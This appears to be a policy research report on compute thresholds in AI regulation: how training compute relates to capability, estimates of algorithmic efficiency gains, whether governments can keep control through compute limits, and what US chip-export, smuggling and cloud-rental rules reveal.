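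Pre-training still matters. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* concludes from OpenAI's published losses that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, but that pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI credits the steep improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. However, the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

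### McCandlish's disclosure

The most direct evidence against a 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some were well below 10^26. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the algorithmic research.

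He gave no totals and did not explain his accounting method, so the claim is hard to check. A count that left out synthetic data would be lower than the one the EU requires. "Most" also means that Anthropic's largest models could be above 10^26. Anthropic has some interest in the claim, which supports the company's proposal for a federal threshold of 10^25 and makes it look unusually efficient. But a company that simply wanted to avoid regulation would have had little reason to say any of this, since McCandlish says that the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most other developers and that publishing the information helps its competitors.

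His statement is hard to compare with David Sacks's claim four days earlier, reported by EconoTimes, that leading models used about 10^27 FLOP. Both could be right if Sacks had other companies in mind. In that case, frontier developers would differ more than tenfold in compute use, and their models could not be ranked by compute. Sacks's figure may also be too high, or fit only the very largest models. Either way, his argument that 10^25 FLOP is a hundredth of the frontier does not work for most of the 2026 Claude models, which each used less than ten times that amount.

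IT之家 also reports a less convincing claim by McCandlish, that the Hugging Face breach fell outside regulation because the rules rely on a threshold of 10^26 operations. That could be true only if OpenAI's agents ran on models trained with less compute than the threshold, and McCandlish concedes that Anthropic does not know how other companies train their models. CalMatters instead blamed the narrow definition of a reportable incident.

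If McCandlish's main claim is true, the reply to Hooker fails for a threshold of 10^26 but may still hold for one of 10^25. He expects the lower threshold to cover additional Claude models, so at least some of them must have been trained with an amount of compute between the two. Heim and Koessler had already suggested that regulators could lower the threshold by about a factor of ten, as a safety buffer for future improvements in post-training. A regulator that expected danger to begin at 10^26 would then have chosen 10^25.

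### What the count leaves out

Reinforcement learning, inference, distillation and specialised biological data can all make a model much more capable while adding very little to its training compute. These gaps in what the compute total counts explain part of the mismatch between compute and capability, and they arise even when a developer reports everything honestly.

#### Reinforcement learning

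The EU and California both count reinforcement learning toward total training compute, but the total does not reflect how much reinforcement learning can achieve. In 2024, Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning and similar steps usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. This was one reason they recommended counting only pre-training.

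Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and spends another 1% on post-training. The total, 8.1 × 10^24, is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If post-training brings the 5- to 20-fold gain that Heim and Koessler cite, the finished model would perform like one pre-trained with 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and given no post-training. In practice, most competing models get post-training too, so its advantage over them would be smaller. But a regulator that chose 10^25 because of what models of that size could do in 2023 would miss this model.

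The training compute total also depends on whether it includes the model's attempts at each problem or only the arithmetic that updates its parameters. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games, and counting only the updates would have captured less than 0.2% of its training compute. Language models use compute differently, but they also have to produce long answers before training can reward the good ones.

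#### Inference compute

DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP to produce a token, at two operations per active parameter. A short answer of 500 tokens takes 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model reasons for 50,000 tokens first, the answer takes about 3.7 × 10^15 FLOP. If the user runs a hundred such attempts and keeps the best, the total is 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP. This is 10,000 times as much compute as the short answer used and may produce a much better result, but the model's training compute is the same in each case.

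These amounts are tiny compared with the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of the original training. V3 would have to produce about 44 trillion tokens before its inference compute matched that. A threshold on total inference would therefore mostly measure how popular a model is, whereas the risk depends on how much compute one user can apply to one hard problem. Hooker pointed out this gap in 2024, and Transformer suggested counting reinforcement learning or inference compute as well. Inference also complicates Kaplan's comparison, because some of o1 and o3's lead over GPT-4.5 comes from the compute they use during the test to reason at length before answering.

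#### Distillation

A distilled model benefits from compute that went into training a different model. Suppose someone takes a small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens with about 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and trains it further on a billion tokens of reasoning generated by V3. Generating this text takes 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP and training on it takes another 4.8 × 10^19, so distillation adds about 0.1% to the small model's total compute.

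The EU would count both of these amounts, while SB 53 is unclear about the first. Neither would count any of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that went into V3, although the small model could not have learned from V3's reasoning without that compute. But counting all of the teacher's training would make every small model distilled from a large one appear to have used as much compute as the large one. That figure would be far too high, because a small model doesn't acquire everything its teacher can do.

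#### Biological models

Some AI models work on a single kind of biological problem. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts protein structures. Heim and Koessler report that such models generally need about a hundredth of the training compute that general-purpose models need. If a general-purpose model takes 10^25 FLOP, a comparable biological model would take about 10^23, a thousandth of the Californian threshold.

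One option is a separate, lower threshold for biology, which President Biden's executive order set at 10^23 operations. By mid-2024, researchers estimated that one model had reached it. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether this approach makes sense. Data quality matters much more for specialised tools than for general-purpose models, and there is little research on whether scaling laws apply to these tools at all. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover many developers. Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold might work better for language models trained on a lot of biological sequence data, but there is little evidence on those either.

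Low compute is not evidence that a tool is dangerous. AlphaFold 2 helps researchers understand proteins, and someone trying to make a weapon would need much more than a predicted structure. But training compute doesn't help a regulator distinguish a useful tool from one that could design a more harmful virus.

### Two kinds of error

A threshold can miss a capable model or catch a harmless one. If McCandlish is right, a threshold of 10^26 misses most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10^25 would probably catch GPT-4, according to Heim and Koessler, but Transformer judged in 2024 that the models of that time gave a would-be weapon maker little more help than a Google search. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary of the California report by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, illustrates the problem with two hypothetical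 models. A small model that helps design malware would deserve scrutiny, while a larger one that companies use only to analyse business data might not.

How much each error matters depends on what the threshold triggers. If it triggers only notification and testing, then when it catches GPT-4, the developer has to spend some time and money, and the tests can show that the model needs no further restrictions. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, that model may go untested unless its developer chooses to test it. This favours a low threshold as long as the duties are light. If exceeding the threshold led to a ban or a long delay, catching harmless models would be a much more serious mistake.

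Lowering the threshold means missing fewer dangerous models but covering more harmless ones. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover about twice as many models by the end of 2028 as one of 10^26. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", and recommend that governments be able to replace the metric as well as change the number. Changing the number is not enough for specialised biological tools, because a general threshold low enough to cover one trained with 10^23 FLOP would also cover almost every model that the EU currently classes as general-purpose.

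## How fast do better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs?

According to the main published estimates, better training methods and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, it would take 10^25 FLOP after about two years at the slowest rate or seven months at the fastest. Researchers are unsure of the true rate, and most of their evidence comes from years when developers were also using far more compute.

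### The life of a fixed threshold

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given capability. If it improves by a factor of r each year, then

**required compute after t years = starting compute ÷ r^t**

and the requirement falls to a given threshold after

**t = log(starting compute ÷ threshold) ÷ log(r)** years.

The table applies both formulas to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

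| Yearly gain (r) | Time until 10^25 is enough | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^23 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 10^24 | 3 years |
| 16 | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.7 years |

A threshold of 10^26 would stop covering this capability almost at once, because the compute needed for the capability starts at 10^26 and falls as algorithms improve. A threshold lasts only if legislators set it below the compute that a dangerous model initially needs. The tenfold safety buffer that Heim and Koessler suggested would last two years at the slowest rate in the table.

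The formula assumes that r stays constant, which cannot hold for long at the higher rates. At 60-fold a year, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 1.3 × 10^17 after five years, or about seven minutes on a single A100 at peak speed. Progress also comes in jumps. Epoch AI's evidence review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on tests of difficult science questions such as GPQA, about as much as two years of progress at 3-fold a year.

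### How researchers estimate the rate

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected over 200 results from two standard tests of text prediction, for models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. A later calculation with updated data widened the range of yearly gains to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. The 2024 study covers only pre-training.

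Its statistical model also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this false assumption could distort the result in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower than estimated. Epoch AI's reviewer, who worked on the 2024 paper, calls the objection potentially devastating.

Other estimates close to 3-fold a year give the eight-month halving time less support than they appear to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares that halving time with a guess of about 4-fold a year from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and another study's estimate of about 3-fold. The 3-fold estimate is based on the prices companies charge for running models, so it does not measure training efficiency.

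Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

**capability = k × log(training compute) + b**

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). With their averages of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, the result is about 6.

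The estimate is very sensitive to k. If Δb stays at 0.297, a k of 0.20 gives a 4-fold yearly gain and a k of 0.12 gives a 12-fold gain. Measuring k required families of models that differed in compute but shared the same methods and data. Only three families had enough information available, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The two oldest gave yearly gains of about 5-fold and 4-fold, and Llama 3.1 gave about 20-fold. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

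*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimates. Scher used a series of score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten tests. For each level, he fitted a line through the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least training compute. The median yearly reduction in the compute needed was 16-fold across levels, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

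The median estimate of the yearly efficiency gain is more believable than the average, which extreme values inflate. At one score level, the fitted line implied a gain of about 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute. Discoveries made in that week can't explain the difference. A reader objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B skewed the results because they used compute inefficiently. When Scher removed both models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

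Scher also compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The second was released seven and a half months after the first, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests, which corresponds to a reduction in training compute of roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and so uses more compute to run, which offsets some of the reduction in training compute. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The reader who had criticised his method then forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model's score would fall about 13-fold within a year.

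These studies measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly others can reproduce a capability with less compute once someone has shown it. Followers know the goal is achievable, and they can often train on the leading model's outputs. Frontier progress is the gain that better methods bring to the most capable models, whose developers have no stronger model to copy.

Catch-up better indicates how long a threshold will cover an existing capability, while frontier progress matters more for when a new danger first appears. Both are hard to measure with benchmarks because developers tune newer models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of progress, including post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

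### Data, scale and small developers

A tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that changes in model design account for a gain that large, and suggests that much of it came from better data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of publicly available designs and text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better designs improved it 3.7-fold. Together they improved it about 15-fold, well below the 44-fold product of the two gains. That is 1.57-fold a year, a rate at which the required compute falls tenfold in about five years. However, their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, and they did not test synthetic data or anything that companies keep private.

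Small experiments may understate progress because some improvements work better at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of model behind nearly all current language models. They also compared it with the LSTM, an older design. Together, the changes they tested made the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at small scale. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test brought the total gain to about 76-fold. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain over roughly the same period.

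Most of the difference seems to come from scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the scale of 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data for a factor of 3.7. This is a very long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million parameters.

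They conclude that large developers have gained much more from better algorithms than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware. This is somewhat reassuring about hobbyists, but much less so about start-ups, because 10^16 FLOP is very little compute. An A100 at peak speed performs that many operations in about half a minute. A start-up that trains a model with 10^24 FLOP is small compared with OpenAI, but it is far above the largest scale in their analysis and would benefit from the improvements that need scale.

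Their results also cast doubt on a steady yearly rate. Mixture-of-experts Transformers appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but only because developers keep training larger ones, and their advantage over ordinary Transformers is a constant twofold. If most past progress was of this kind, the compute needed for a fixed capability would drop when someone invented a better method and then stay level until the next invention. Scher's data suggest a more continuous fall from 2023 to 2025, though distillation and better data may explain much of it.

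### Why a threshold has to move in two directions

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. Through the access effect, more developers can afford a capability that only the largest could reach before. Through the performance effect, everyone gets a better model for the same money, so the largest spenders reach new capabilities first. The paper extends an argument about data from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020).

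In their model, the amount of compute a developer can buy depends on hardware prices, and the performance it gets from that compute depends on algorithmic efficiency. The effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms on cost therefore multiply. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, at Heim and Koessler's estimated cost of $70 million. If hardware performance per dollar doubles over two years and algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the cost falls to about $3.9 million by the end of that period. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year, it falls to just under $1 million.

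Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at a few large developers and spread later. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the time in between to prepare defences, for example by having large developers use their better models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour the attacker even if the defender has the better model. This time is lost if a large developer releases a dangerous model's parameters. It is also less certain that the developers with the largest training runs will reach dangerous capabilities first if McCandlish is right that Anthropic has advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, because the largest run may not produce the most capable model.

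The access effect is a reason to lower a compute threshold, and the performance effect is a reason to raise it. To keep covering models at a fixed level of danger, a law has to divide its threshold by r every year. To cover only the frontier, it has to raise its threshold as fast as the largest training runs grow, which is about 4.1-fold a year in Kumar and Manning's forecast. If both thresholds start at 10^26 and r is 3, then after two years the first is 1.1 × 10^25 and the second is 1.7 × 10^27, about 150 times as high.

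As algorithms improve, the threshold has to fall to keep covering equally dangerous models, which increases the number of models to monitor. By the rough rule based on Kumar and Manning's forecast, the number of new models above a fixed threshold grows by about 9 each year. If the threshold falls 3-fold a year, the number grows by about 16 each year, and if it falls 16-fold, by about 27. Most of the additional models would be harmless, and a growing share of them would come from small companies.

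### Does a shortage of compute slow algorithmic research?

Researchers need compute to find better algorithms as well as to use them. If they can confirm an improvement only with large experiments, a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and thresholds would stay useful for longer.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is high, more research labour can make up for a lack of chips. If it is close to zero, the scarcer input limits progress, and adding a million automated researchers without adding chips achieves almost nothing.

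In Whitfill and Wu's basic model, labour and compute replace each other easily. Their second model, which accounts for frontier experiments growing along with AI models, gave an elasticity of substitution of about zero, meaning that labour and compute can barely replace each other. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how much frontier-scale experiments matter. Whitfill and Wu also warn that their measures of research compute and wages are limited.

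Some evidence suggests that large experiments do matter. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement may look modest in a small experiment and prove important only at scale. Conversely, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs and fail in large ones.

Better data may be an exception. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, noted that automated researchers could test many past improvements in training data simply by trying them on models. Epoch AI made a similar point about the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, and observed that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute.

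Later economic work has refined the question but not answered it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute used for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training, and treats a shortage of any of the three as something that could slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges Whitfill and Wu's point but leaves shortages of experimental and training compute out of its model. Its conditions for runaway progress therefore concern only whether AI can replace human researchers.

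Epoch AI's reviewer expects compute to strongly limit algorithmic progress, but gives about a 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a year once AI research is automated. After such a year, a capability that had needed 10^26 FLOP would need 10^21, a hundredth of the lowest threshold in the EU's rules. Tracking only large training runs would give a government no warning of this change.

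### How long can governments control AI through compute?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of MIRI asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide to. Barnett considers a system much stricter than any current law. States would ban training above a set amount of compute and move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also restrict research that could weaken the ban. People could still use existing models.

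As algorithms improve, developers can train a dangerous model with less compute than the ban allows, so governments have to lower the limit. Eventually the training fits on a group of chips too small for anyone to monitor, and in the extreme case on a single consumer graphics card. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. He gives no date when control would fail and sees no clear point of no return, so he advises governments to act early. He also thinks they would need to restrict research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

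The threshold formula gives rough dates for when an unmonitored cluster could train a dangerous model. Suppose the largest such cluster has 16 H100 chips. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That would be enough to train a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today after 5.7 years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, 3.5 years at 6-fold, 2.2 years at 16-fold and 1.5 years at 60-fold.

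These dates assume that we know how much compute the dangerous capability takes today, but nobody does, as Barnett says. His "few months" also depends on how far below that amount the ban sets its limit. A limit at half the dangerous amount would last eight months if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, and two months if it falls 60-fold. A limit at a tenth would last two years at the 3-fold rate.

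Barnett cites a range of 3- to 60-fold, but the upper end probably doesn't apply to the situation he describes. The 60-fold figure is Scher's catch-up rate, and followers catch up partly by learning from a stronger model. If the ban worked, no model with the dangerous capability would exist for them to learn from. By preventing large training experiments, the ban would also slow research further if Whitfill and Wu's second model is right.

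Automated research could raise the rate again, because the ban would still let people run existing models. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to achieve far less once AI systems can do the research. His argument is therefore strongest for a ban that starts after that point.

Barnett's conclusion also applies less to the laws now in force. A ban fails if one developer secretly trains a catastrophic model, but a government can still learn a good deal from a notification rule that misses some models. Barnett says his measures are less useful to governments that accept less assurance.

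Algorithms may also improve faster than governments can build better ways of monitoring chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for chips that count their own operations. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that getting enough of them into use would take another 4 years. Over those five and a half to eight years, a 3-fold yearly gain would cut the compute needed for a capability by a factor of 420 to 6,600. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take between 2.4 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^22, so the chips would have to detect training runs far below the 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP that triggers the heavier duties in today's laws. Ansari considers cloud companies' billing and usage records ready for monitoring now, because the companies already collect them.

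## What do chip-export and cloud-computing rules allow a government to see?

Chip-export and cloud-computing rules let a government see who buys advanced AI chips abroad, where sellers ship them and, since November 2026, which foreign data centres rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They reveal very little about what anyone trains on the chips and almost nothing about training methods. The most detailed rules are American, because US companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. The US wrote these rules to keep computing power away from China and other rivals, so they reveal little about a dangerous model that an American company trains in the US.

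### Who holds a record of a chip

A chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it. A designer such as Nvidia sends its design to a foundry, which makes the chip, and another company packages and tests it. An exporter ships it abroad, usually inside a server. A data-centre operator installs the server, a cloud company rents out time on it, and a customer runs a training job.

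| Who holds the record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry and packaging company | The chip's designer, the designer's parent company, the number made | Who will use the chip |
| Exporter | Buyer, destination, type of chip, quantity, date | What happens after delivery |
| Data centre | Chips installed, electricity used, direct customers | What the customers compute, and for whom |
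| Cloud company | Account holder, chip-hours, network traffic | The model, the data, chips rented elsewhere |
| Customer | The whole training run | Nothing, but outsiders see only what the customer discloses |

The early steps of the AI supply chain are the easiest to watch because few companies carry them out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts one to three companies at many steps of the chain. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

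In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, added checks at the factory with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and therefore need a licence, unless it can show otherwise. To show this, it has to know who designed the chip and where the designer's parent company is based.

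No company has a record of the whole chain. Belfield proposes a registry that would give each advanced chip a unique number and log every change of owner, with random audits to check the entries. Without such a registry, a government has to combine the records of four or five companies, some of them outside its jurisdiction. The chain is shorter for the largest developers. Google, for example, trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so no separate cloud company has a record of the training run.

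### What US export controls cover

The US requires a licence to export chips above set performance levels. Its October 2022 rule also considered how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. The H800, which DeepSeek used for V3, fell outside the rule because its connection was slower. The US dropped the connection test a year later. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the revised rule added a limit on performance density so that buyers could not get the same computing power by combining more, smaller chips.

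The 2023 rule applies to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company is located elsewhere. The department repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026. JBizNews' *U.S. Closes Loophole That Allowed Advanced AI Chips to Reach Chinese Firms* (2026) presents the guidance as closing a loophole for overseas subsidiaries.

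The US Commerce Department used to presume that it would deny licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but since January 2026 it has considered applications case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the buyer to have adequate security procedures and an independent laboratory in the US to test the chips. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Its newer Blackwell chips still cannot be sold to China.

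In November 2026 the department extended its licensing requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. In the five countries, buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports.

### What licences and reports reveal

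A monthly report is a fairly complete record of a sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists its contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, the quantity, the date, and the chip's total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the department's measure of computing power. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic,

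**TPP ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.**

These figures let an official estimate the most computation a buyer could use for training. Suppose a seller reports 5,000 H100s for a data centre in Malaysia. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, enough to train six models at the EU's threshold but too little for one at California's. The report doesn't show whether the chips are training a model, answering users' questions or sitting idle.

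Export records also leave out domestic sales. Nvidia needs no export licence to sell a chip to an American company for a data centre in Texas. Sales of less advanced chips can also be large. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from selling them to China in the three months to October 2026.

### What smuggling and foreign rental hide

Once a smuggled chip leaves the exporter, its records are false or missing. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. An indictment four months earlier described a route through Thailand and Malaysia. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks that each handled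 transactions above $100 million.

At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 H100s, which could perform 4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. A single network of that size could therefore supply enough chips to train a model above the EU's threshold. Nobody knows how many networks remain undetected, so these cases can't show what share of the trade the authorities miss. Rounds's bill, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information.

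Foreign rental is a different problem because the chip stays where the exporter said it would go. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as US controls on China tightened. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly address renting computing power to one. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could therefore, apparently, rent them lawfully in a neighbouring country.

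The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax together spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) over three years, nearly half of it on renting computing power for training, according to Business Standard's *Two more Chinese AI players prepare for IPOs*. The article does not say how much of that computing power they rented abroad, but it reports that many Chinese firms rent from Microsoft and Amazon in Southeast and West Asia.

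### Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek remarks

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking US export rules. He wrote that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him, but its headline goes further than his statement, which did not say that Moonshot had trained K3 itself on those chips. Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) noted that he published no evidence.

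A week later, The Information published a more specific report, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Asianet Newsable's summary, *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips and combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because none had enough alone. This supports Kratsios on the type of chip but doesn't settle where the chips were, since a Chinese cloud provider can run servers in Thailand.

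Documents filed with regulators in Beijing, which came to light in November, placed 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in China. Moonshot AI signed contracts in August to rent the servers, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens* reports that Moonshot disputed the filings' accuracy and that its name disappeared from them after Bloomberg asked about it. It is unclear whether anyone had a licence for the servers.

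Even if the filings are accurate, they can't show how Moonshot trained K3, because the contracts date from the month after its release. The filings do suggest that a Chinese developer could still get such chips at a high price, since the stated value of each server was about 350% above the going rate in the US. The chain is also hard to follow from outside. After four months of attention from the White House and the press, the public still had no confirmed record of which chips trained the model.

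DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, described a chip shortage in remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026. By his account, training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, and Huawei had offered him just 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Huawei expects to make 750,000 of the chips this year for all Chinese AI companies, so Liang's request would have taken more than a quarter of them.

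A company director speaking to investors may have reasons to blame a supplier, and Huawei has not confirmed the numbers. But The Information separately reported waits of up to six months for large servers with Chinese chips. Transformer, which favours export controls, concludes that the controls are holding China back. The director's remarks are better evidence for that conclusion than for any claim about what a government can see, because a shortage of Nvidia chips pushes developers towards Huawei's, and US licence records do not show who buys those.

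### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to check their location. According to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, the version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose this requirement, using whatever techniques were feasible by then. Chip companies would also have to report credible signs that their products had been diverted.

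One proposed technique checks how far a chip is from a trusted server by timing its reply. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The check works only if the key stays inside the chip.

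The bill is close to becoming law. A House committee approved it in March 2026, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final package, according to Eastland. Congress still had to pass that package, but it has passed the annual defence bill every year for half a century. Either location tracking or a system for monitoring inventory would satisfy the current text.

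Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and perhaps infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some of its customers abroad, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for US government audits. That weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, although it is easier to track chips when customers cooperate than when a determined smuggler is trying to evade the check.

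A location check would help against smuggling, because a server registered in Malaysia should not respond from China. It would not detect companies renting chips that are where they are registered. If Moonshot used GB300s in a Thai data centre that had bought them openly, every chip would have passed the check.

### The November 2026 rule on foreign rental

The Commerce Department addressed rental with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the US if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this threshold equals about 750 H100s, which agrees with the TPP formula.

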